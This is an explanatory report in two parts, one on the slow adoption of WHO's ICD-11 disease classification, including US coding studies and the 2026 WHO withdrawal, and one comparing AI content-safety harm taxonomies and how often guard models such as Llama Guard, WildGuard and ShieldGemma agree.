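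WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation*, a page of answers for governments, explains that WHO stopped maintaining ICD-10 in 2018 but would still add emergency codes to both revisions in another pandemic. This protects countries that have not switched, but it also removes one of their reasons for switching.

### How a disease keeps its identity

In ICD-10, a disease's code also shows its place in the list. The code for pneumonia begins with J because the respiratory chapter uses that letter. If WHO had moved pneumonia to the infections chapter, the disease would have needed a new code, and old records would still have had the old one.

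ICD-11 separates a disease from its place in the classification. *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure* (Chute and Çelik, 2022) describes a large store of concepts called the Foundation, from which WHO draws shorter lists. (Çelik works on the classification at WHO.) Each concept has a permanent identifier and can belong to several groups. The Foundation puts pneumonia under both lung infections and infectious diseases, so it can accommodate both sides of the old argument about which axis to classify by.

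A statistical list can't do this, because a death that belonged to two groups would count twice. The people who draw up a list therefore choose one group for each disease. In the main ICD-11 list, which covers deaths and illness, they kept pneumonia under lung infections. An agency that studied infections could ask for a list that made the other choice:

| | Identifier for pneumonia | Group | Code |
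|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 142052508 | Lung infections and infectious diseases | None |
| Main ICD-11 list | 142052508 | Lung infections | CA40 |
| Invented list for an infections agency | 142052508 | Infectious diseases | X12 |

A computer could match CA40 to X12 through the shared identifier. If WHO itself moved pneumonia in a later update, statisticians could follow it the same way.

This works only if somebody stored the identifier. *The new chronic pain MG30 category and diagnostic specificity in quality registries*, a paper on Swedish pain clinics, gives the example of chronic low back pain and chronic neck pain, which have separate identifiers but share the code MG30.02. A clinic that recorded only the code could not later separate its back patients from its neck patients. Rare diseases have the same problem. *The rendering of human phenotype and rare diseases in ICD-11* explains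 that many have their own entry in the Foundation but fall into a residual category in the main list. Software adds these residual categories to each list automatically, and they have no Foundation entries of their own.

A category's meaning can also change while its identifier stays the same. ICD-11 counts some short attacks as strokes that ICD-10 did not. Working out how many cases this adds still requires bridge coding, in which the same records are coded under both revisions.

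### Combined codes, public proposals and shared software

ICD-11 lets coders add detail by joining codes. For a patient with ringing in both ears, a coder can join MC41 (tinnitus) to XK9J (bilateral). WHO therefore doesn't need a separate category for every combination of disease, body part and severity.

The drawback is that one coder may use a ready-made code for an illness while another combines several codes to say the same thing, so a count of either would miss some patients. WHO's software has rules for recognising such combinations and replacing them with the ready-made code. These rules rely on formal definitions, which existed for just over 3,000 entries when Chute and Çelik wrote. The Foundation then held about 70,000 concepts, and work on the definitions had stopped before it was finished.

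Anyone can now propose a change online, though this doesn't give them a vote. Patients and individual doctors had no such route when Bertillon circulated his drafts to chosen experts. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) reports more than 18,000 processed proposals from contributors in 99 countries, but that figure doesn't show how many WHO accepted.

Developers can connect their software directly to WHO's copy of the classification, which handles about 4 million requests a day. WHO also supplies DORIS, a program that selects the underlying cause of death. Under ICD-10, the American ACME program sometimes contained rules that WHO had not yet circulated. If countries all use DORIS, they can get new rules from one place, though they could still run different versions of the program. WHO's *ICD-11 2026 Release* (2026) included code changes and a new version of these rules.

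### How many countries use ICD-11?

In the latest official count, from the May 2026 fact sheet, 132 countries were "at various stages of implementation", including countries that had only begun translating ICD-11.

| Date | Countries | What WHO counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 35 | Countries that had adopted ICD-11 |
| Early 2023 | 64 | Countries in different stages of implementation |
| May 2024 | 132 | 72 had started, 50 were running pilots, 14 were collecting or reporting data |
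| Autumn 2025 | 132 | 72 had started, 60 were running pilots, collecting data or both |
| May 2026 | 132 | No breakdown |

The first two figures come from an American trade article, RACmonitor's *Where in the World is ICD-11?* The article noted that WHO had not said whether countries were using ICD-11 for deaths, illness or both. The 2025 figures come from slides published by the Czech health statistics institute, ÚZIS (2025). The groups for May 2024 add up to 136, so WHO presumably counted a few countries twice. The total has not changed in two years, so either adoption has slowed sharply or WHO has not updated its figures.

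The best indicator of actual use is therefore the number of countries and areas that had begun to collect or report ICD-11 data by May 2024, which was 14. WHO has not broken this count down by purpose, so its figures don't show how many use ICD-11 for deaths, hospital records or payment. Other evidence suggests that progress differs among these three uses.

**Deaths.** WHO's online service processed 70,000 death certificates in the three months before the May 2026 fact sheet, less than 0.5% of the about 15 million deaths worldwide in a three-month period. The true share may be higher, because countries can also run the software on their own computers. Rwanda is one country working on this use, and its civil registration project manager was due to present its experience at a WHO session on mortality reporting in September 2026, according to WHO's *From Medical Certification of Cause of Death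 to Statistics* (2026).

*Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* describes China's national pilot. A pilot can reveal coding problems without requiring every hospital to change its systems.

Payment seems to be the use that is furthest behind. In December 2025 WHO was still developing a DRG system for ICD-11. Without one, a country that pays hospitals by DRG would have to rebuild its own groups around the new codes.

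Germany is in that position. On 2 December 2026 the doctors' journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported that BfArM, the federal institute for drugs and medical devices, could not foresee when ICD-11 would replace the German version of ICD-10 for official purposes. BfArM had published a German test version about ten months earlier, but it said Germany first had to evaluate how the change would affect payments to hospitals and doctors, quality control, and the formula that shares money among health insurers according to how ill their members are.

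### Could the United States do without its own version?

If ICD-11 had enough detail for American hospitals, the United States could save the cost of writing and maintaining another national version and keep its list from diverging from the international one. ICD-10-CM, for instance, lacks ICD-10's category for unspecified diabetes, so coders put such cases under type 2.

ICD-11's designers hoped to reduce the need for national modifications. Harrison and colleagues (2021) wrote that ICD-11's Foundation includes every category in the main national versions of ICD-10, and that countries might need to modify ICD-11 much less than earlier versions, or not at all.

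Kin-Wah Fung and colleagues at the US National Library of Medicine and the National Center for Health Statistics tested the idea by trying to translate 1,725 ICD-10-CM codes into ICD-11 without losing any meaning (Fung, Pickett and colleagues, 2023, *A practical strategy to use the ICD-11 for morbidity coding*). They chose 909 codes that hospitals and doctors often use, mostly from Medicare claims. Medicare patients are mainly over 65, so the researchers took codes for pregnancy, newborn babies and birth defects from a medical centre in Nebraska. The other 816 were all but one of the codes for digestive diseases.

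For each code, they first looked for an exact match in the main ICD-11 list. If there was none, they tried four further steps, each of which would require more maintenance or make the American list differ more from WHO's.

| Step | Codes it solved | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Use a code from the main list | 607 | 35.2% |
| Use a more detailed concept from the Foundation | 195 | 46.5% |
| Combine existing codes | 740 | 89.4% |
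| Combine codes after adding a new detail code | 122 | 96.5% |
| Write a new main code | 61 | 100% |

Incisional hernia with gangrene needed the second step, because the main list has only incisional hernia, while the Foundation has a separate concept for the kind with gangrene. Some pregnancy codes needed a new detail code for the first trimester, and "do not resuscitate" needed a new main code.

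The study makes a full American version look unnecessary, since coders could use existing ICD-11 content to represent almost nine codes in ten if they combined codes. Without combinations, coverage falls to 46.5 per cent, even with the Foundation's extra detail. The claim by Harrison and colleagues also looks too generous given this lower figure, unless they meant to include categories that coders can build by combining codes.

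Combining codes would change much of the daily work of coding, because more than half of the frequently used codes in the study needed a combination of existing ones. Hospitals would have to train coders to build these combinations, and both hospitals and insurers would need software that could send and read them. This would make the switch more expensive, even though combining codes could spare the United States from having to write a national version.

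Among the smaller problems, the researchers found 59 codes that shared an ICD-11 equivalent with another code, which would make it hard to translate new records back into the old categories. For example, both unspecified and obstructive sleep apnoea became obstructive sleep apnoea. They left out the last digestive code, for faecal impaction, because ICD-11 includes it under constipation, while coders using ICD-10-CM must keep the two apart.

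Fung and colleagues describe their figures as a best case. Two specialists did the recoding, and nobody outside the team validated it. The percentages weight every code equally, so they don't show what share of patients ICD-11 would cover. The study measured whether the codes could carry the same meaning, and did not estimate what it would cost thousands of organisations to use them.

### Five years of recommendations

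NCVHS, HHS's advisory committee on health data, tried to start preparations early. In November 2019, six months after the World Health Assembly adopted ICD-11, it asked HHS to study different ways of making the switch and to begin explaining it to the health industry. It also wanted the government to negotiate with WHO so that copyright would not prevent American use. In September 2021 it repeated the requests for research and outreach.

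By late 2022 the committee was concerned enough about the lack of follow-up to set up its own working group. NCVHS's *Urgent Need for a Central Coordinating Entity for Planning and Adopting ICD-11* (2024) then recommended that HHS immediately put one office in charge of ICD-11 for uses other than classifying deaths, with enough money to do the job. It also recommended that one federal representative speak for the United States at WHO on those uses until the office was ready.

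The second request addressed an immediate problem. Nobody was coordinating the several American officials and private experts who sat on WHO's groups. Other countries were already negotiating agreements on how to code illness with ICD-11, and the committee warned that these agreements could restrict ICD-11's structure to the United States' disadvantage. Experts agreed that somebody should lead but disagreed about who, suggesting various federal agencies, a public-private partnership and a medical specialty society.

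HHS agencies did carry out some of the research. Fung's study addressed a question that the committee had raised in 2019, and CDC asked the industry about using ICD-11 to code illness. AHA, the hospital association, replied that AI would be critical to working out the costs, and cited a survey in which nearly half of respondents said their organisations used AI or machine learning for coding, documentation or similar work. Such tools could make combined codes much easier to use, but hospitals and insurers would still have to change over on the same date.

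### After the withdrawal from WHO

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. HHS's *Fact Sheet* states that the government has stopped funding WHO and ended its official participation in WHO's committees and technical working groups. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reports that WHO does not consider the withdrawal complete until the country pays the roughly $278 million it owes.

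The fact sheet does not mention the ICD. American billing has continued as before, because American law requires ICD-10-CM regardless of WHO membership. During the year of notice, the government announced a meeting in September 2025 on new diagnosis codes, with topics including hypothalamic obesity and withdrawal from the sedative medetomidine (Federal Register, 2025). CDC's committee still accepts proposals, according to CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee*, and hospitals have a new edition of the codes for the 2027 financial year.

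The United States could still adopt ICD-11, because WHO publishes it under a free licence with no membership fee. But the licence prohibits distributing altered versions, so an American edition with new codes would presumably need WHO's agreement. This makes the 2019 copyright question more important now that the two sides have little official contact.

The withdrawal also presumably ends the United States' obligation to adopt new revisions for its death statistics, since that obligation came from WHO membership. The government has also given up its official role in decisions about ICD-11, less than two years after its own advisers asked for a stronger one. American doctors and scientific societies can still submit proposals online, but other countries will decide on them. If the United States later adopts ICD-11, the list may suit its hospitals less well than it could have, and the country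 may then want a national version after all.

### Has the delay become shorter?

It is too early to compare the full delays, but the two revisions can be compared at the same point after adoption. The World Health Assembly adopted ICD-10 in May 1990, and it took effect in January 1993. ICD-11 reached both steps exactly 29 years later, so December 2026 corresponds to December 1997. At that point the United States was still coding deaths under ICD-9, and Australian hospitals had not yet begun to switch. The United States will match its last delay in billing only if it still uses ICD-10-CM in October 2044.

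Adoption of ICD-11 is therefore not clearly behind that of ICD-10, but there is little sign that ICD-11's design has sped it up, especially for payment. To show that it had, someone would need to find out how many countries were collecting data under ICD-10 by about 1995 and compare that with the 14 using ICD-11 in May 2024.

ICD-11's design mainly makes changes easier to write. It has plenty of space for new codes, which ICD-9-CM had run out of, and national lists that used to diverge can now share identifiers. These improvements help most after a country has switched to ICD-11, when it can adopt small updates instead of preparing for another complete revision. They help less for a country still on ICD-10, which must first change its codes, software and payment rules.

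Crosswalks, the WHO tables that match ICD-10 categories to ICD-11 ones, do not solve this problem. WHO warns countries against using them to convert records automatically because many categories have no exact equivalent. WHO also sets no penalty for staying on ICD-10, and countries may keep using it for as long as necessary.

ICD-10-CM may be locked in again, but the evidence does not yet pass the test. NCVHS considers it out of date, and Fung's study suggests that ICD-11 could replace most of it. But there is no good estimate of the cost of switching, which was part of what the committee asked HHS to study in 2019. Without one, nobody can tell whether the United States is keeping ICD-10-CM because switching would cost too much or because no office is responsible for planning the switch.

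## Where did AI content-safety categories come from, and how far do they agree?

Since 2022, companies, an industry consortium and governments have written separate lists of AI harms, each for its own purpose. Most include hate, sexual content and violence, but far fewer include bad medical advice or political content. Guard models that label the same chatbot answers agree much more often than they would by chance. Still, two well-known ones probably agree on only a little over half of the answers that either flags.

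### Lists made for filters

OpenAI opened its Moderation API, a service that checks text for harmful content, to outside developers in 2022. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes it as the hate speech filter for ChatGPT. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 categories for the service, covering six subjects: harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other seven categories mostly mark worse or more urgent cases. Hate has a second category for threats, and self-harm has separate ones for intent and for instructions. These divisions are useful in a filter because a company might show a helpline number to someone who says they intend to hurt themselves but block a request for instructions.

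In 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a model that checks both the user's prompts and the chatbot's answers. Its third version also has 13 categories, but they follow the criminal law more closely, with separate categories for violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons. The list also includes privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and "specialised advice", none of which has a category in OpenAI's list.

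### A list made for a test

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, began by measuring how fast computers run machine-learning programs. At the end of 2023 it set up a working group to write a benchmark, or standard test, for comparing the safety of chatbots. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, report that the group's four weekly meetings typically drew more than 100 participants. They also thank outsiders, including the British regulator Ofcom, the Antisemitism Policy Trust and the Human Trafficking Foundation, for advice and feedback.

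Version 0.5 defined 13 hazards but tested only seven of them, with 43,090 prompts the group generated from templates. It covered one situation, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. The group published it to get comments, withheld the names of the chatbots it had tested, and told readers not to use it to judge real systems.

The first full version, AILuminate 1.0, covers 12 hazards. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that the working group chose them by consensus. Anyone could join the group, but most members were researchers and engineers. The paper's contributors include employees of Nvidia, Google, Meta, Intel and Qualcomm, many academics, and one official from the European Commission's AI Office. Some of the people who chose the hazards therefore worked for companies whose chatbots the benchmark could grade. They knew how such systems fail,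 but they also had a reason to prefer hazards that their employers' products could avoid.

The group wanted a list simple enough for companies everywhere to adopt, so it aimed for a minimum and expected some companies to be stricter. It sorted the hazards into three groups:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
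- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property.
- **Contextual:** sexual content and specialised advice, which covers health, law, money and elections.

A tester can leave out a contextual hazard that does not matter for the product being tested. Bertillon's shorter lists served a similar purpose. Twelve of Llama Guard 3's 13 categories correspond to these hazards, and the remaining one, elections, falls under specialised advice in this taxonomy.

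Most of the definitions let a chatbot give information about a hazard but not enable, encourage or endorse it. The paracetamol answer given to the man with toothache would probably pass, because the usual maximum dose is common knowledge, which the rules allow, and the answer does not encourage deliberate self-harm. It would also pass as specialised advice, because it came with a warning. Without one it would fail even if the dose was right, because raters check only whether medical advice carries a disclaimer and must not judge its accuracy. This makes rating faster and more consistent, but a wrong dose with a disclaimer would also pass under this hazard.

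Raters also do not have to decide which hazard a bad answer belongs to. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each hazard, and an answer fails if it is unacceptable under any of the 12 hazards. A chatbot that defames someone in reply to a prompt about hate therefore fails the hate prompt. This avoids most arguments about where one category ends and another begins, but it makes the results less useful for counting how often each kind of harm occurs.

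### A list made for regulation

China's current list is in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), names 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism |
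| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, breaching privacy |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content in medical or financial services |

The standard sets numerical requirements for testing against these categories. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The company must update the questions at least monthly and its list of banned keywords at least weekly, so the tests can change quickly while the categories stay the same.

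The standard is also meant to prevent excessive refusals. A second bank must contain at least 500 questions that the chatbot should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and culture.

Companies including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped draft this list, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. But state bodies issued it, and officials use it when they register AI services. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published an English translation, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

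CSET had already translated a 2024 predecessor, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET noted that people in many countries recognise some of the risks in that document, such as copyright infringement and the disclosure of personal information, while other risks reflect Chinese censorship. The current list has the same mixture. Unlike AILuminate, it has no separate category for self-harm or child sexual exploitation, so a tester would presumably put a question about suicide methods under endangering someone's health.

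### How much do the lists overlap?

These categories also appear in the rules AI companies publish about what their customers may do. For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), researchers read 16 such policies from nine companies, along with eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. They read every line themselves, without using language models, and sorted the risks they found into 314 categories and 45 broader groups.

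The 45 groups are a better basis for comparison than the 314 categories, which make the subject look more fragmented than it is. The researchers created 132 of the categories by combining lists, 72 from types of privacy violation and types of data, and 60 from discriminatory acts and protected characteristics such as race or age.

The researchers combined related documents into 13 sets of company policies. Every set covered harassment, privacy violations and other criminal activity, and all but one covered child sexual abuse. The policies overlapped less in their details. The researchers divided harassment into 11 forms, including threats, bullying and publishing someone's private information, and no company named more than six.

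Other groups appeared in very few policies. Only DeepSeek and Baidu, both Chinese, mentioned disrupting social order. Only Stability AI, known for its image generators, mentioned non-consensual nudity. No company mentioned harm to workers' rights and jobs, although the White House executive order on AI then in force did. The EU's data protection law and AI Act together mentioned 23 of the 45 groups, but the AI Act set mandatory requirements for only seven.

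A company's rules may still cover a risk that its policy doesn't list. The French company Mistral, for instance, relied on a general ban on illegal content instead of listing political and economic harms. Companies can also easily rewrite these policies. OpenAI's 2024 version dropped its entries on depicting violence and on military uses, and added detail about political manipulation. The findings on particular companies are therefore probably out of date, but the broad agreement on a few subjects also appears in the guard models' categories.

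The largest collection of lists is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of the risks named in other people's frameworks. Its first edition, in August 2024, covered 43 frameworks. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, reported that even the most thorough of them left out about 30 per cent of the risks in the collection. The database's *Repository Update* (2025) announced a fourth version with more than 1,700 risks. Adding up the frameworks in each release gives a total of 74. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the database, listed no later version on its website in August 2026.

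Part of the 30 per cent gap comes from differences in purpose. The repository includes frameworks about robots, automated science and loss of control over AI, which a chatbot's hate speech filter isn't meant to cover. But the repository's growth also shows how readily people write new lists. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that inconsistent taxonomies leave safety tests with duplicate categories and blind spots, and proposes another list, with 94 risk dimensions. The guard model paper *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) instead adopts an existing list of 28 categories as its default, because a new one could introduce its own biases and inconsistencies.

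### Different names for the same thing

Some differences between lists are only in naming, and a crosswalk can remove them. For example, OpenAI uses "harassment" for what Amazon's filter calls "insults". But categories with similar names can cover different content.

The categories in AI safety datasets can differ in more than name. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined examples from nine datasets and merged overlapping categories, first into 19 and then into 15. For instance, it merged one dataset's "violence and physical harm" with another's "violence, aiding and abetting". Carrying the old labels straight over to the new categories produced mismatches, so three AI models relabeled every example. The paper accepted 20,133 labels on which all three models agreed about both whether the example was safe and which categories it violated. Human annotators then reviewed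 the disputed examples.

### Different boundaries

Chua and colleagues, at Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university, built RabakBench, a set of harmful and harmless texts in Singlish (Singapore's local English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They used it to test 13 guard systems. Eleven had their own categories, which the team had to match to RabakBench's six: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and all other misconduct.

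Suppose someone tells another person that he is so stupid he must have failed his primary school exams. RabakBench treats this as an insult, because the remark does not refer to a protected characteristic such as race. The mapping leads to a different category in each of four other systems:

| System | Category that the mapping links to insults | What else the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | Hate | Attacks on protected groups |
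| OpenAI Moderation | Harassment | Threats have a separate category |
| Llama Guard 3 | Defamation | Damage to someone's reputation |
| Qwen3Guard | Unethical acts | Discriminatory remarks and other immoral behaviour |

The table shows where the mapping would place the remark, but in practice a system might label it differently or let it through. Defamation is an especially poor match. AILuminate, whose hazards correspond closely to Llama Guard's categories, limits defamation to verifiably false statements that are likely to injure a living person's reputation, and a playground insult hardly fits that definition. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that some imprecision was unavoidable, and they base their main results on whether a system flagged a text at all.

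These boundaries affect harm counts. If a company switched from OpenAI's filter to Microsoft's, its total for hate could rise just because insults now counted as hate. It could correct this by adding its old totals for harassment and hate together. A company that switched the other way would have to relabel its old messages to correct its figures, because Microsoft's category does not separate harassment from hate.

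Two lists can also define the same word differently. *Digital Guardians* (2025) tested OpenAI's service and Google's Perspective API on reader comments from German newspapers. The two services and the test data defined hate speech differently, which limited comparison of the results. RabakBench uses eight protected characteristics drawn from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, and sexuality is not among them. Its labelling instructions therefore classify derogatory language about sexuality as insults. Under a list that protected sexuality, the same language would count as hate.

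The taxonomies also differ in their use of residual categories. The Chinese standard has four, including "other types of discriminatory content". AILuminate has none, so an answer will pass if it does harm in a way that none of its 12 hazards describes. RabakBench's "all other misconduct", the largest category in the data, covers everything from spreading rumours to computer crime, so readers can learn little from its total about what people wrote.

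### Different judgments of what is harmful

Lists can also differ on whether to include a type of content at all. The mapping by Chua and colleagues shows roughly how common this is among the 11 systems with their own categories.

| Subject | Systems with a category for it |
|---|---|
| Hate | 10 |
| Sexual content | 10 |
| Self-harm | 7 |
| Privacy | 5 |
| Copyright or other intellectual property | 5 |
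| Specialised advice | 4 |

Even these counts exaggerate the agreement, because three of the systems (Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard) use the same 13 categories. But a company that leaves a subject out of its filter may deal with it elsewhere, for instance by filtering for privacy in a separate product.

Subjects outside the common core also seem to get less attention from the people who train guard models. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models against the rules of real platforms and regulators, using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. On Instagram's rules, the average score was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. A company could quickly add a rule against misrepresenting one's identity to its written policy, but its filter would miss many violations.

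Some lists conflict on the same content. AILuminate allows a chatbot to demean people for their profession or political affiliation, because its hate category covers only sensitive personal characteristics. The Chinese standard counts discrimination based on occupation as a risk, so a contemptuous joke about lawyers could violate it but be acceptable under AILuminate. The Chinese standard also lists harm to China's national image as a risk, which has no counterpart in AILuminate.

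They also judge medical advice by different tests. For services that give medical information, the Chinese standard treats gross inaccuracy as a risk, while AILuminate's raters look for a disclaimer. If a chatbot told the man with toothache to take ten times the safe dose but to ask a pharmacist as well, the answer would pass AILuminate's test for specialised advice and violate the Chinese standard. If it gave the correct dose with no warning, the results would be reversed. A crosswalk could match "specialised advice" to "medical information services", but the judgments would still differ unless one of the organisations changed its criterion for dangerous advice.

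### How often do guard models agree?

Having several guard models label the same answers tests how often the differences between lists matter in practice, which comparing the lists alone does not show. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used Llama Guard, WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma to label answers from chatbots that look up documents before they reply.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

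*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means the judges always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Llama Guard and WildGuard scored 0.66. The other two pairs, both involving ShieldGemma, scored 0.47 and 0.48.

Most of the answers were harmless in the models' view, which makes 0.66 less impressive than it sounds. On average Llama Guard flagged 14 per cent of the answers and WildGuard 20 per cent. If they had flagged answers at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 716 out of 1,000, mostly because both left the answer alone. A kappa of 0.66 implies that they actually agreed on about 903. Of these, they would both have flagged about 122, while only one of them flagged each of the remaining 97. So they agreed on roughly 56 per cent of the answers that at least one of them flagged. (This assumes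 that the average rates apply to the answers behind the kappa figure.)

The three models flagged similar shares of answers, between 14 and 20 per cent, but each was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm. Replacing one model with another would therefore change which answers were blocked, and a company that compared only the overall percentages might miss this.

Human judges do not agree perfectly either. For *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, two annotators agreed on the safety of 1,236 out of 1,440 answers, with a kappa of 0.71. That is only slightly higher than the kappa for Llama Guard and WildGuard, though the answers were different and kappa depends heavily on the mixture of cases. The same annotators agreed 98 per cent of the time about which variety of Arabic an answer used, but their kappa was only 0.42, because nearly all the answers were in the standard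 variety, which made chance agreement high.

Agreement was higher in *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), which compared Llama Guard 3 with two general-purpose models. Kappa fell below 0.6 in only one test scenario. The researchers suspect that the judges used different criteria there, and point out that agreement cannot show which labels are correct.

None of these figures separates disagreement caused by different lists from disagreement caused by model errors. Differences in category names cannot lower a kappa based only on "safe" or "unsafe", but differences in boundaries, judgments and accuracy can. Giving several models the same list is one way to isolate the effect of the lists. In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three general-purpose models from different companies to sort texts about finance, medicine and law into one list of 13 harms or mark them as harmless. At least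 two of the three models chose the same category for all but 4.8 per cent of the texts. This suggests that a shared list helps a good deal, although agreement between two of three models is an easy standard to meet, and the researchers had generated many of the texts to be harmful.

RabakBench suggests that other things matter at least as much as a shared list of categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies texts according to a policy supplied by the user, had an average F1 score of 81.65 out of 100 when given RabakBench's own definitions. Qwen3Guard scored 82.26 using its own, quite different categories. WildGuard, which only classifies texts as harmful or not, scored 78.89 on the Singlish texts but 2.32 on the same texts in Tamil. Most of the systems also flagged a Singlish phrase about jumping onto the railway track as self-harm, though Singaporeans commonly use it to express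 frustration. A shared list would not have corrected either problem, because the models had trouble interpreting what people wrote.

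## Are AI harm taxonomies becoming hard to change?

Some uses of AI harm taxonomies are becoming harder to change, but no taxonomy has clearly locked in yet. The most likely candidate is the list of hazards that MLCommons wrote for its AILuminate benchmark, because other organisations have built guard models and tests on it. However, changing lists is easier with newer guard models, which can read a different list each time they run, and with AI that can relabel old examples cheaply. A list is probably hardest to change when several organisations use it to compare results, because none of them can change it alone.

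### Who reuses the MLCommons list

Meta built Llama Guard 3 in 2024 on a draft of the MLCommons list that had a separate category for elections. Version 1.0 of the list merged elections into specialised advice, but Llama Guard 4 and the multilingual guard model PolyGuard, both released afterwards in 2025, kept the separate category.

The name "MLCommons taxonomy" now refers to several different lists. *SalamahBench*, the Arabic safety test, describes both models as following the MLCommons taxonomy, but the version it prints has 12 categories and none for elections. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes Llama Guard 3 as having 14 MLCommons categories. One of the 14 is probably Meta's own addition, for misuse of tools that run code. *Bielik Guard* also describes an earlier Polish guard model, HerBERT-PL-Guard, which adopted Llama Guard's list with 14 harmful categories.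 If a company reports only that it uses "MLCommons categories", a reader can't tell where it counts a false answer about polling dates.

Meta may have kept elections as a separate category in Llama Guard 4 because it trained the model partly on data derived from its predecessor's training data, or because it prefers to keep elections separate. The difference matters little, because anyone can add the elections and specialised advice counts to get the count for the version 1.0 category.

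### What SalamahBench lost in the conversion

SalamahBench draws its harmful prompts from nine datasets, five in Arabic and four translated from English. It assigns them to the MLCommons categories to stay compatible with what others in the field were starting to use. Of its 8,270 prompts, 3,503 (42 per cent) are in a residual category called "Others". SalamahBench reports results for this category separately but leaves it out of the average across categories.

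Many prompts went there because the source datasets divided harm differently. X-Safety, for instance, has categories for subjects and for tricks such as role play, and 10 of its 14 categories had no clear place in the MLCommons list. The conversion also put similar labels in different categories.

| Label in the source dataset | Dataset | Category in SalamahBench's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | LinguaSafe | Violent crimes |
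| Terrorism or extremism | AraSafe | Others |
| Insult | RTP-LX and X-Safety | Hate |
| Harassment and bullying | HarmBench | Others |
| Causing material harm by spreading misinformation | WildGuardMix | Others |
| Causing material harm by spreading misinformation | Arabic Dataset for LM Safeguard Evaluation | Specialised advice |

A researcher could not use the violent crimes score to learn how chatbots handle terrorism, because some of the relevant prompts are in the Others category.

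The 42 per cent figure is probably too high a measure of what the MLCommons list leaves out. Annotators could only accept or reject the category proposed for each prompt. If they rejected it, the prompt went to Others, even if another named category would have suited it. In a random sample, both annotators judged 390 prompts harmful, and 99 of these (25 per cent) had been in Others before the check. The final share of 42 per cent is much higher, so the check probably sent many more prompts there.

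Adopting the list changed the data in other ways. The source datasets had so few prompts about defamation that the researchers wrote 100 more with AI help, and the finished benchmark has 116. The researchers dropped LinguaSafe's severity levels because the benchmark only distinguishes safe answers from unsafe ones. They also classed several categories from one Arabic dataset as harmless, including regional issues and controversial historical events, because MLCommons does not treat such topics as hazards in themselves. That judgment may be reasonable, but it replaced one made specifically for Arabic-speaking users.

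### Labels in training data and model weights

The developer of a guard model with a fixed list of categories has to relabel data and retrain the model to change that list. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), Nandwana, Lim and colleagues at the games platform Roblox tested such models on an unfamiliar list, Roblox's own 25 categories, which include profanity, political figures and directing users to other platforms. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 3.5 out of 100 on Roblox's test. Much of the content that Roblox forbids is acceptable under Llama Guard's own list, so the score mostly reflects a difference in rules. Still, a company with Roblox's rules could not rely on Llama Guard 3 without retraining it.

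The work of relabelling data was once a strong reason not to change a taxonomy, but AI has greatly reduced that work. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard model from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, combined public datasets that used different categories. It translated the old labels into its own list, then used AI models to confirm or replace each one. On a set of examples that people had labelled, the AI labels matched the human ones on whether an example was safe or unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time. The finished collection has about 2.5 million texts and 600,000 examples with images. Labelling the texts alone by hand would take about 7,000 hours at ten seconds each.

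People still help check the results. For SalamahBench, two AI models judged the candidate prompts, then human annotators reviewed all 10,754 of them.

Old labels persist from one model to the next. But a laboratory that wants a new list of harms can now relabel its data at modest cost, so labels alone no longer seem enough to lock in a list.

### Guard models that read the definitions

Policy-conditioned classifiers can also remove the need for retraining. In October 2025, OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons through the user's written policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI made it by further training its gpt-oss reasoning models on this task. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, such models let a company change its rules and put them into use "in hours, not weeks".

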